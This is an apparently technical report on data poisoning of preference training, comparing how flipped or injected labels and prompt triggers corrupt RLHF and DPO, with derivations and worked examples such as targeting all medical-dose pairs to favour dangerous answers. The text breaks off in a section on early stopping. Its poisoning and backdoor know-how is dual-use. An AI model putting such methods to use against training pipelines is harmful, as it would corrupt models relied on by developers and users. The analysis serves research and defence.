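# How corrupted preference labels affect RLHF and direct preference optimisation

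## The two training methods and the ways their labels can be corrupted

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which a language model that can already write fluent text learns which answers people prefer. Someone reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, responses and mark together form a preference pair, and the mark is its label. Two methods for learning from these pairs are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict the labels, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without the separate model.

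Both methods treat the preference labels as correct, so anyone who can deliberately mislabel some of the data has a way to steer the trained model. The same wrong labels may do different damage under each method.

Some papers, including *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), count DPO as a kind of "offline RLHF". Below, RLHF always means the two-stage method.

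### The reward model

The two-stage method for training language models goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers picked the best of four responses, a reward model learned from those picks to score responses, and the language model was then trained to earn higher scores. OpenAI scaled this up for InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. InstructGPT is a useful example of a real labelling operation, so this report returns to it several times.

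To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

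When two responses have equal rewards, each wins 50% of the time. The better response wins 73% of the time with a reward gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. DPO depends on this property. The model also implies that preferences are transitive, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, point out that real people violate both assumptions.

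Honest labellers sometimes choose the worse response even when the model holds exactly, and they do so in practice too. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard and labellers judged independently, that figure would mean that about one label in six went against the majority view, even if every labeller were honest. This much honest disagreement makes deliberately wrong labels hard to detect.

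Training the reward model $r_\phi$ is then ordinary classification. With $y_w$ for the response marked as preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. A pair costs little when the preferred response already scores well above its rival, and a lot when the model has them in the wrong order.

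Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. One dishonest ranking can therefore corrupt up to 36 pairs. Averaging the loss over all the pairs from one prompt reduces the damage, but the number of corrupted pairs can still be much larger than the number of dishonest rankings.

### The policy objective and its optimum

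In the second stage the language model itself trains. The literature calls it the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The model as it stood before preference training, usually after some fine-tuning on example answers, is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The aim is to raise the expected reward without straying too far from the reference:

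$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far two distributions differ; it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference, so a lower $\beta$ allows larger changes. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. Without it, the policy drifts toward text for which high scores don't indicate good output.

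The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. This stage uses no preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A corrupted label can therefore affect the policy only through its effect on the reward model.

PPO searches for the optimum by trial and error, but the optimum has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Take one prompt and fold the reward into the logarithm:

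$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So divide it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and call the result

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

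The objective now equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$.

The exponential magnifies small reward differences when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal odds and their rewards differ by 1, the gap at which labellers split 73 to 27. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy favours the higher-reward response by 2.7 to 1, roughly as the labellers do. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio is 7.4 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$, a common default, it is about 22,000 to 1. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a mild majority among the labels into near-certainty in the model, even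 when corruption has tipped that majority the wrong way.

### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO by running the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, an optimal policy also gives away its reward. Take logarithms and rearrange:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

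The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Write $\rho^*(y) = \pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how many times likelier the optimal policy makes a response than the reference does. Subtract one reward from the other, and the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

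$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\rho^*(y_w)}{\rho^*(y_l)}.$$

Now put this expression into the reward-model loss where the reward gap used to stand. The policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of the unknown optimum, so the ratio becomes $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right).$$

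DPO uses the reward-model loss, but replaces the reward model's output with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training needs only the fixed list of pairs, so the policy never has to generate a response and PPO is unnecessary.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, the implicit form can represent every reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This shift changes neither preferences nor the best policy.

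RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if they use the same preference pairs, the pairs are enough to determine the reward of every response, the models are flexible enough to fit anything, and training reaches the optimum. This result does not require the labels to be true, so in theory corrupted labels harm both methods equally. Any difference in practice must come from failures to meet these conditions. The reward model in RLHF must extrapolate to responses that nobody labelled, and PPO stops short of the optimum. DPO trains only on responses in the dataset, and, as Raheja and Pochhi note, its KL penalty holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there.

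Corrupted labels can also affect the reference policy. When no suitable fine-tuned model is available, Rafailov and colleagues build the reference by fitting a model to the preferred responses in the preference dataset. A flipped label then trains the reference policy on the wrong response, as well as corrupting the DPO loss. The same problem arises in RLHF if its first fine-tuning step reuses the preference data.

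### Who can get at the data

Crowdworkers are the obvious candidates for corrupting labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. If the work had been split evenly, each contractor would have supplied 2.5% of the labels. Most studies report the poisoning rate, which is the share of training pairs an attacker has corrupted. In a team of that size, a 5% rate would mean two contractors corrupting every label they supply.

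Some pipelines let a crowdworker control more than the label, and researchers disagree about how realistic this is. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, modelled their attacker on the pipeline behind a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which a single annotator wrote the prompt and then chose between two model responses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, objected that annotators can typically only adjust rankings. Both descriptions fit real pipelines. OpenAI's labellers wrote prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, but most later prompts came from customers. Having different people write the prompts and choose between the responses is a simple precaution, which Rando and Tramèr mention, but it only protects pipelines designed that way.

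Ordinary users can also corrupt the labels wherever a provider trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who is a user with no special access. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model writes every response. Choosing the prompt gives the attacker some influence over what the model writes, which a crowdworker who only ranks responses does not have.

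The people who supply datasets can also corrupt labels. Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners prefer to reuse public preference data rather than gather their own, which means trusting whoever assembled it. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies an attacker who adds new pairs to an existing dataset but controls nothing else about training. A dishonest maintainer of the dataset could also alter or remove the existing pairs.

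Finally, some labels come from a language model that judges the responses against a written rubric. This method produces a growing share of synthetic preference data. Anyone who can alter the rubric or the judging model could corrupt these labels. One small change would affect every pair of a certain kind, so the errors would look far more like a planned attack than like scattered mistakes.

### What an attacker can change, know and want

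The weakest attacker can only flip labels, swapping which response in an existing pair is marked as preferred. An attacker who can inject data adds new pairs. Yang and colleagues stress how different the two are. Flips leave the size of the dataset unchanged and can exploit only comparisons already in it, whereas an injector can write whatever pair would be most useful. For its proofs, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) assumes an injector much more powerful than real attackers will be. This injector knows the whole training set-up and, for any desired difference between two responses in the model's feature space, can find a pair of responses with that difference.

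An attacker with a third power, editing prompts, can plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. Routine tests miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. An untriggered attack aims to change behaviour on ordinary prompts. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO against both. They flipped the label in both attacks, and for the backdoor they also added a trigger to the prompt.

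An attacker benefits from knowing about the model because some label flips do more damage than others. An attacker who knows nothing about it can still pick pairs by reading them. One with access to the model, or to a reward model trained on clean data, can estimate which pairs matter most. These estimates may not transfer well between models. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, had almost no overlap with those for two other models of the same size, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of the most influential 0.5% of pairs. An attacker who has to guess which model will be trained on the data therefore loses much of the advantage of these estimates.

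An attacker's simplest aim is to make the model worse, but most studies assume a more specific one. Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who wants longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by length, and who wants safety to stay intact to avoid scrutiny. In the theoretical papers, the aim is to bring the trained policy within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a complete target policy $\pi^\dagger$ with the fewest label flips or injected pairs. The table compares the main studies.

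| Study | Prompt | Responses | Label | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | untouched | untouched | flipped | longer answers, everywhere or after a common opening word |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, untriggered | untouched | untouched | flipped | harmful answers everywhere |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, backdoor | trigger added | untouched | flipped | harmful answers after the trigger |
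| Rando and Tramèr | written by attacker, with trigger | from the model | set by attacker | harmful answers after the trigger |
| Hillel and colleagues | written by attacker | from the model | set by attacker | false facts, insecure code |
| Yang and colleagues | untouched | untouched | flipped | a chosen target policy |
| Nika and colleagues | new pairs | new pairs | new pairs | a chosen target policy |

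### Random flips, Huber corruption and a budget of chosen flips

Theorists need a precise definition of label corruption, and they use several that sound alike. How useful a guarantee is depends on which definition it assumes.

Start with random flips at a fixed rate $q$. Every label flips with probability $q$, independently of everything else. If honest labellers would prefer the better response with probability $p$, the dataset shows it as preferred with probability

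$$\tilde p = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2q)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

For any $q$ below one half, $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so random flips weaken the observed preferences but don't reverse them, given enough data. At $q = 5\%$, a true reward gap of 1 looks like about 0.89, and a gap of 3 looks like about 2.3. Some organisations might add such flips on purpose. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) treats random flipping as a privacy method called randomised response, which lets each labeller deny having given any particular answer. The flip rate is then public, so a learner can correct for it.

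More realistically, the flip rate can vary from pair to pair, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes. Mistakes are more common on hard or misleading comparisons. The formula above still applies to each pair, but the order reverses on any pair whose flip rate exceeds one half.

Huber corruption, named after the statistician Peter Huber, brings in an opponent. As Weng and colleagues define it, each label comes from the honest source with probability $1-\alpha$ and from an arbitrary bad source with probability $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below one half. If the bad source favours the better response with probability $b$, then

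$$\tilde p = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\, b.$$

Random flips are the special case $b = 1-p$. The worst choice is $b = 0$, a source that always favours the inferior response. At $\alpha = 5\%$, this reverses the order only where honest labellers were nearly tied, with $p$ below 52.6%, or a reward gap under about 0.11. The adversary chooses the bad labels, but the pairs that receive them are picked at random, so the bad labels can't be concentrated on particular pairs.

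Random flips and corruption can occur together, and their order matters. A learner who knows the random flip rate $q$ can correct for the flips by scaling up the labels by $1/(1-2q)$. This scaling magnifies any corruption introduced after the flips, whereas the flips weaken earlier corruption along with the true signal, so scaling only restores it to its original size. Weng and colleagues prove that corruption after the flips does more harm.

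Some corruption models replace random flips with an adversary who chooses which labels to flip, up to a limit. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) let the attacker flip the labels of any set of at most $K$ pairs out of $N$. The defender sees the resulting dataset and knows an upper limit on $K$, but has no clean labels, even for validation. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar limit in a setting where data arrives over time and the adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it.

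Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also call their model Huber contamination, but their attacker inspects the whole dataset and then rewrites up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, responses as well as labels. This attacker is stronger than one with a budget of chosen flips, and much stronger than Huber corruption as Weng and colleagues use the term. A method that withstands the strong attacker also withstands the weak one, as long as the number of bad labels stays within the limit, but the reverse does not hold. The meaning of "robust to Huber corruption" therefore depends on which definition a paper uses.

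Robust training methods usually assume one of these kinds of label corruption. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides existing methods into those that assume an explicit noise model, such as a known flip rate, and those that optimise for the worst case within a set of distributions around the data. According to Yang and colleagues, almost none of this work before their own dealt with strategically chosen flips.

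### Five per cent at random and five per cent by choice

Suppose a company has 1,000 preference pairs. In 50 of them, one response gives a safe dose of a medicine and the other gives a dangerous dose, and honest labellers always prefer the safe response.

In a dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, 50 of them about medical doses, flipping 5% of the labels at random changes about 50 labels, including two or three of the medical ones. The medical labels still favour safe doses by roughly 19 to 1, so any sensible training method should still produce a model that prefers them. If an adversary instead flips the labels on all 50 medical pairs, the poisoning rate is still 5%, but every medical label now favours the dangerous answer, while the other 950 labels are correct. A reward model trained on this second dataset could rank 95% of a clean test set correctly while getting every question about doses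 wrong.

The adversary needs to flip only 26 of the 50 medical pairs, 2.6% of the dataset, to create a bare majority for the dangerous answers. The chance that random flips at 5% would do the same is less than one in $10^{20}$. The exponential in the optimal policy amplifies the effect of this small majority. If the 50 pairs are treated as repeats of a single comparison, 26 labels against 24 correspond to a reward gap of only 0.08 in favour of the dangerous answer. But at $\beta = 0.1$, with a reference policy that gives the two answers equal odds, the optimal policy picks the dangerous one 69% of the time.

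Real data is messier, since pairs on one topic affect what the model does on others, but Wang and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, trained a model on it by RLHF, and compared its answers with those of a model trained on clean labels. The attack was meant to make answers longer. The poisoned model gave the longer answer on 73% of prompts when the flips were carefully chosen, and on 57% when they were random. The chosen flips also did less visible harm. An outside classifier rated 9.9% of answers harmful with chosen flips, compared with 13.7% with random flips and 7.4% with clean labels.

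Even this comparison probably understates the gap. The "random" flips in that experiment came only from pairs in which the shorter response had won, so every flip favoured longer answers. Flips drawn at random from all pairs would have pushed in both directions and largely cancelled out.

Careful selection does not always make an attack more effective, though. Rando and Tramèr let an attacker pick the most harmful conversations for a backdoor and found that the effect on the reward model was close to that of picking at random. This is probably because every edited pair had the same trigger in its prompt and favoured the same kind of response, so choosing the pairs more carefully could add little.

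### What labels alone cannot do

A backdoor needs its trigger to appear in the training prompts, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot plant a secret one. The attacker can instead use something the prompts already contain. Wang and colleagues chose a common opening word of questions as their trigger and flipped labels only on pairs that had it. The poisoned model then gave longer answers than the clean one on 70% of the prompts with that word and on 54% of those without it. The attack works, though it also somewhat affects prompts without the trigger, and ordinary users will often activate it because the word is so common.

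Flips also cannot introduce new content, because they only change which of two existing responses is marked as preferred. If no response in the dataset recommends a certain product or repeats a certain falsehood, no pattern of flips can directly reward doing so. Flips can only strengthen or weaken traits that vary within the existing pairs, such as length, caution, flattery or willingness to help with something harmful, and the number of suitable pairs limits the size of the effect. Yang and colleagues formalise this for a simplified version of DPO, in which each flip has a fixed effect on training. The attacker can only choose which flips to make, and no combination of flips can reach some target policies. Determining whether a given target is reachable is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

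Even an attacker who edits prompts faces an extra obstacle in RLHF. Rando and Tramèr assume that the prompts used to train the reward model are reused in the PPO stage, so the policy trains on prompts containing the trigger. If the PPO prompts come from elsewhere, as InstructGPT's did from customers, the reward model may contain the backdoor without the policy ever being trained on the trigger. DPO has no second set of prompts, so the policy trains directly on the poisoned ones.

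Most backdoor studies edit prompts as well as labels, and the lowest poisoning rates in the literature come from them. Pathmanathan and colleagues use a universal trigger for most of their results, though they call such triggers less practical because annotators would need to be able to add them. When they only flipped labels, DPO was much harder to poison. The untriggered results are therefore more relevant to a team whose outside labellers only choose between two responses to fixed prompts. The backdoor figures apply directly if those labellers also write the prompts, or if the team trains on ratings from its users.

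## Tracing what a flipped label does to each method

Exact RLHF and exact DPO turn the same wrong labels into the same policy, as a small example shows. The example has one prompt with two possible responses, A and B, and a reference policy that gives each a 50% chance. Labellers compare the two 100 times and prefer A 80 times. An attacker then flips some of the 80 labels that favour A.

In RLHF, the reward model has only one quantity to fit, the gap $g = r(A) - r(B)$. With $n_A$ labels for A and $n_B$ for B, its loss is

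$$-\,n_A \log \sigma(g) \;-\; n_B \log \sigma(-g).$$

The loss is smallest where $\sigma(g)$ equals A's share of the labels, which gives $g = \log(n_A/n_B)$, the log-odds of the labels. The optimal policy then favours A by

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{g/\beta} = \left(\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO minimises the same loss with $\beta \log(\pi(A)/\pi(B))$ in place of $g$, because the equal reference probabilities cancel. Setting that expression equal to $\log(n_A/n_B)$ gives the same ratio $\pi(A)/\pi(B)$ as RLHF, so one table covers both methods.

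| Labels flipped | Labels for A and B | Fitted log-odds | Chance of A at $\beta = 1$ | Chance of A at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 70 and 30 | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 30 | 50 and 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 40 and 60 | −0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy's probabilities match the label proportions, so each flip lowers A's probability by one percentage point. At $\beta = 0.1$ the first ten flips raise B only from about one answer in a million to one in 4,800, which a test on a few hundred samples would probably miss. When the labels are almost evenly split, a single flip at this $\beta$ moves the policy by ten percentage points. A low $\beta$ therefore makes corruption hard to detect until B is close to a majority of the labels, and further flips then make the policy choose B almost every time.

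Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved the equivalence for any finite set of pairs, regardless of how well they cover the possible responses. The proof requires exact training, a policy model that can express the best policy, and a reward model that can represent the same set of reward functions as the policy can implicitly.

### What one flip does to the gradient

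Real models are trained in small steps against the gradient of the loss, so a flipped label first changes the gradient. In their paper on poisoning attacks, Yang and colleagues derived this change for log-linear policies, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features $\psi(x,y)$ minus a normalising constant. Training changes only the weights $\theta$.

For one pair, let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the other. Let $z$ be the implicit reward gap between them, the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. The normalising constants cancel and the reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of $z$ is simply $\beta v$. The two possible labels then give these gradients:

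$$\text{correct label: } -\sigma(-z)\,\beta v, \qquad \text{flipped label: } +\sigma(z)\,\beta v.$$

Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the flipped gradient minus the correct one is exactly $\beta v$, which doesn't depend on the current weights. A flip therefore changes the gradient by the same amount at every step of training, and anyone who knows the features can compute that change beforehand. Yang and colleagues use this identity to bound the number of flips an attacker needs, and later to design a defence that drops the pairs with the largest $\beta\lVert v\rVert$.

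The same algebra applies to the reward model. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a flip shifts the gradient by $v$, without the factor $\beta$. In DPO, $\beta$ scales the gradients from honest labels as well as the shift from a flip, so a low $\beta$ doesn't make DPO less sensitive to flips than a reward model, at least in the simple case. In the table, the tie comes at 30 flips for every $\beta$.

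For policies in general, including neural networks, the shift becomes

$$\beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

This is still exact, but it changes as the model trains. Yang and colleagues list three resulting limitations. Computing the shift takes a separate backward pass for each pair. An attacker can use the shift to make a target policy a stationary point of the poisoned loss, but training may settle elsewhere. A small leftover gradient at the target also no longer guarantees that the trained policy will be close to it. RLHF adds a further limitation, because the identity describes only the reward model, and the effect on the policy depends on everything that happens in the second stage.

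The two gradients also show why a flip matters most on a pair the model already ranks confidently. Their weights, as fractions of $\beta v$, are as follows.

| Gap $z$ in favour of the better response | Weight of the correct label | Weight of the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

A correctly labelled pair with a gap of 3 contributes almost nothing to training. If its label is flipped, the pair pushes the model in the wrong direction at nearly full strength. It takes about 20 correctly labelled copies to balance one flipped copy.

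In the A/B example with clean labels, training stops when the total pull is 16 on each side. The 80 labels for A have a weight of 0.2 each, and the 20 labels for B have a weight of 0.8 each. Flipping ten labels from A to B changes the totals to 14 for A and 24 for B. The difference is ten, one unit per flip, as the identity requires. Training then resumes until the gap has fallen to 0.85, where the total pull is 21 on each side.

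One flip also moves the fitted gap further when the labels are lopsided. Going from 95 labels against 5 to 94 against 6 lowers the log-odds by 0.19, while going from 50 against 50 to 49 against 51 lowers them by only 0.04. But reversing a lopsided preference takes far more flips, so near-ties remain the easiest targets for an attacker who wants to reverse one.

A reward model weights its pairs by the same formula, with its own reward gap as $z$, so a single flip gives no reason to expect either method to be more fragile. Theory and experiments on other possible sources of a difference mostly use clean labels, so their implications for flipped labels are inferences, and often weak ones.

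### Reward models and policies of different capacity

The equivalence theorem requires that the reward model and the policy can represent the same things. Real pipelines often break this condition. InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of up to 175 billion parameters.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when one of the models is too limited, assuming unlimited clean data and exact training.

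| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy model cannot** | RLHF at least as good | depends on the case |

When the policy is too limited, RLHF can still learn the right reward and then find the best policy available. DPO fits the policy directly to the preferences, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest reward. When the reward model is too limited instead, RLHF loses information that DPO would have kept. In small experiments with a version of GPT-2, RLHF did better when half the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained.

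*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO for linear rewards and log-linear policies. With $n$ pairs, $d_R$ reward features and $d_P$ policy features, the estimation error grows as $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and as $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. RLHF does better when data is scarce relative to the number of features, which Nika and colleagues consider the usual case for language models, and DPO does better when data is plentiful. If no linear reward function matches the true one, RLHF has an error that more data cannot remove, while in DPO, lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows can shrink the corresponding term.

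Shi and colleagues found that a reward model can learn from fewer pairs than a DPO policy when the true reward depends on only a few features, even if both models have the same number of features. The reward model can exploit the reward's simplicity. A DPO policy writes one token at a time, and the right probability for each token depends on everything the policy might write next. The policy therefore has to learn a mixture of the reward and the reference policy's probabilities, which is more complicated than the reward alone.

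Random flips at rate $q$ shrink the signal in the labels by a factor of $1-2q$, so estimating it equally well takes roughly $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many pairs. At $q = 10\%$ that is 56% more data, which should hurt DPO more than RLHF because DPO already needs more data. A small reward model also has less capacity to memorise scattered flips, which again favours RLHF.

Flips chosen by an attacker could reverse the advantage. If an attacker flips labels wherever the shorter response won, the corrupted labels follow a simple rule, that the longer response wins, and a reward model that learns simple rules easily will learn this one. If the flips are confined to one narrow topic, a coarse reward model might not fit them, but it would probably fail to fit the honest labels on that topic too. The results for clean labels are proved, and small experiments support some of them. Extending them to flipped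 labels is conjecture, and which method the flips favour depends on the attack.

### A response that nobody compared

If the example has a third response, C, and the reference policy gives each response a one-in-three chance, the labels still compare only A with B. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that almost never writes C can fit the labels as well as one that writes it 99% of the time. Likewise, any score the reward model gives C fits the data.

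How often the policy writes C therefore depends on how each model generalises. Suppose the attacker has flipped 40 labels, so that B leads A by 60 to 40, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the model treats C as unrelated to the others and training starts with equal scores, C's score stays halfway between those of A and B. The policy then writes A 1.5% of the time, B 87% and C 11.5%.

Now suppose B is longer than A, C is longer than B by the same amount, and the model scores responses only by their length. The labels imply that each step up in length adds 0.41 to the reward, so the policy produces C 98% of the time, even though C appeared in none of the labelled comparisons, flipped or not. RLHF and DPO again give the same result if they use the same features. In practice, a reward model scores a whole response while a policy predicts it token by token, so the two may well generalise to C differently.

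In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to argue that DPO is riskier than RLHF. Their reference policy gives two responses a 50% chance each and a third no chance. The data contains one comparison, between the first two. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and never writes the losing one minimises the DPO loss. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor, and the third response's reference probability is zero. They conclude that every exact RLHF solution is also a DPO solution, but not the reverse.

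The second half of that conclusion depends on a response having zero probability. Language models give every response some probability, so each DPO solution is also the exact RLHF solution for some reward model that fits the labels equally well. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) objected in *The Importance of Online Data* that the example also needs labellers who never disagree and lets the learned reward be arbitrarily wrong.

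Song and colleagues replaced it with a more careful argument about coverage, meaning how well the responses in the dataset represent those a policy might produce. Global coverage requires a limit on how many times likelier *any* policy could make a response than the reference policy does. Local coverage requires this limit only for policies close to the reference in KL divergence. They proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the best policy, while RLHF with fresh samples needs only local coverage.

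Global coverage technically holds whenever the reference gives every response some probability, but the limit can be too large to be useful. If the reference gives each token in a 100-token answer a 50% chance, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so a policy could make it about $10^{30}$ times more likely.

There is also some evidence that responses missing from the preference data gain probability in practice. When Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 11% to 23%. Their reward model overrated some missing responses too, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy away from them. Song and colleagues discuss a related pattern, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, so the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair.

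A flipped label teaches the wrong preference between A and B, on top of this uncertainty about C. The coverage results suggest that DPO is more exposed to accidental side effects of that kind. An attack that teaches a simple rule, such as "longer is better", could still do more damage to RLHF if the reward model extrapolates the rule well. The coverage separation is proved for clean labels, so neither prediction about flipped labels follows from the proof.

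### Fresh samples and fixed pairs

RLHF scores responses that the policy has just written, so training can search for the responses that a corrupted reward model overrates most. DPO does not involve this search. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes PPO's poor results in its experiments to this search, and found that DPO did better there. The reward models it tested had ordinary errors, not ones introduced by an attacker.

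Fresh samples gave better results in other experiments. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that only the training pairs differed. One group learned from the original human comparisons. For the other, the current policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on those same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The models trained on fresh samples won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries.

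This is puzzling because fresh samples contain no new information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of training pairs by adding prompts made almost no difference, so quantity was not the reason. The separate reward model predicted held-out human labels better than DPO's implicit reward, even though both started from the same model and data. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their account, training a reward model first finds a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are good by some simple rule.

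With flipped labels, the same mechanism could help or hurt. If the flips are scattered, a reward model that learns a simple rule will not fit many of them, and its rankings of fresh samples will contain fewer errors than the original labels. If the flips follow a simple rule, the reward model will apply that rule to every new response, including responses to prompts that no labeller saw. In either case, fresh samples cannot restore a preference that the flips have erased from the data. Experiments have measured the advantage of fresh samples with clean labels and the danger of overrated responses, but neither experiment included an attacker.

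### Training that stops early

Neither method trains to its exact optimum, and stopping early should limit a flip's effect. In the A/B example with 40 flips and $\beta = 0.1$, training to the exact optimum leaves A with a 1.7% chance, while stopping halfway to the fitted log-odds leaves it with 12%. With clean labels, stopping halfway still gives A 99.9%, so stopping early does little harm in this case.

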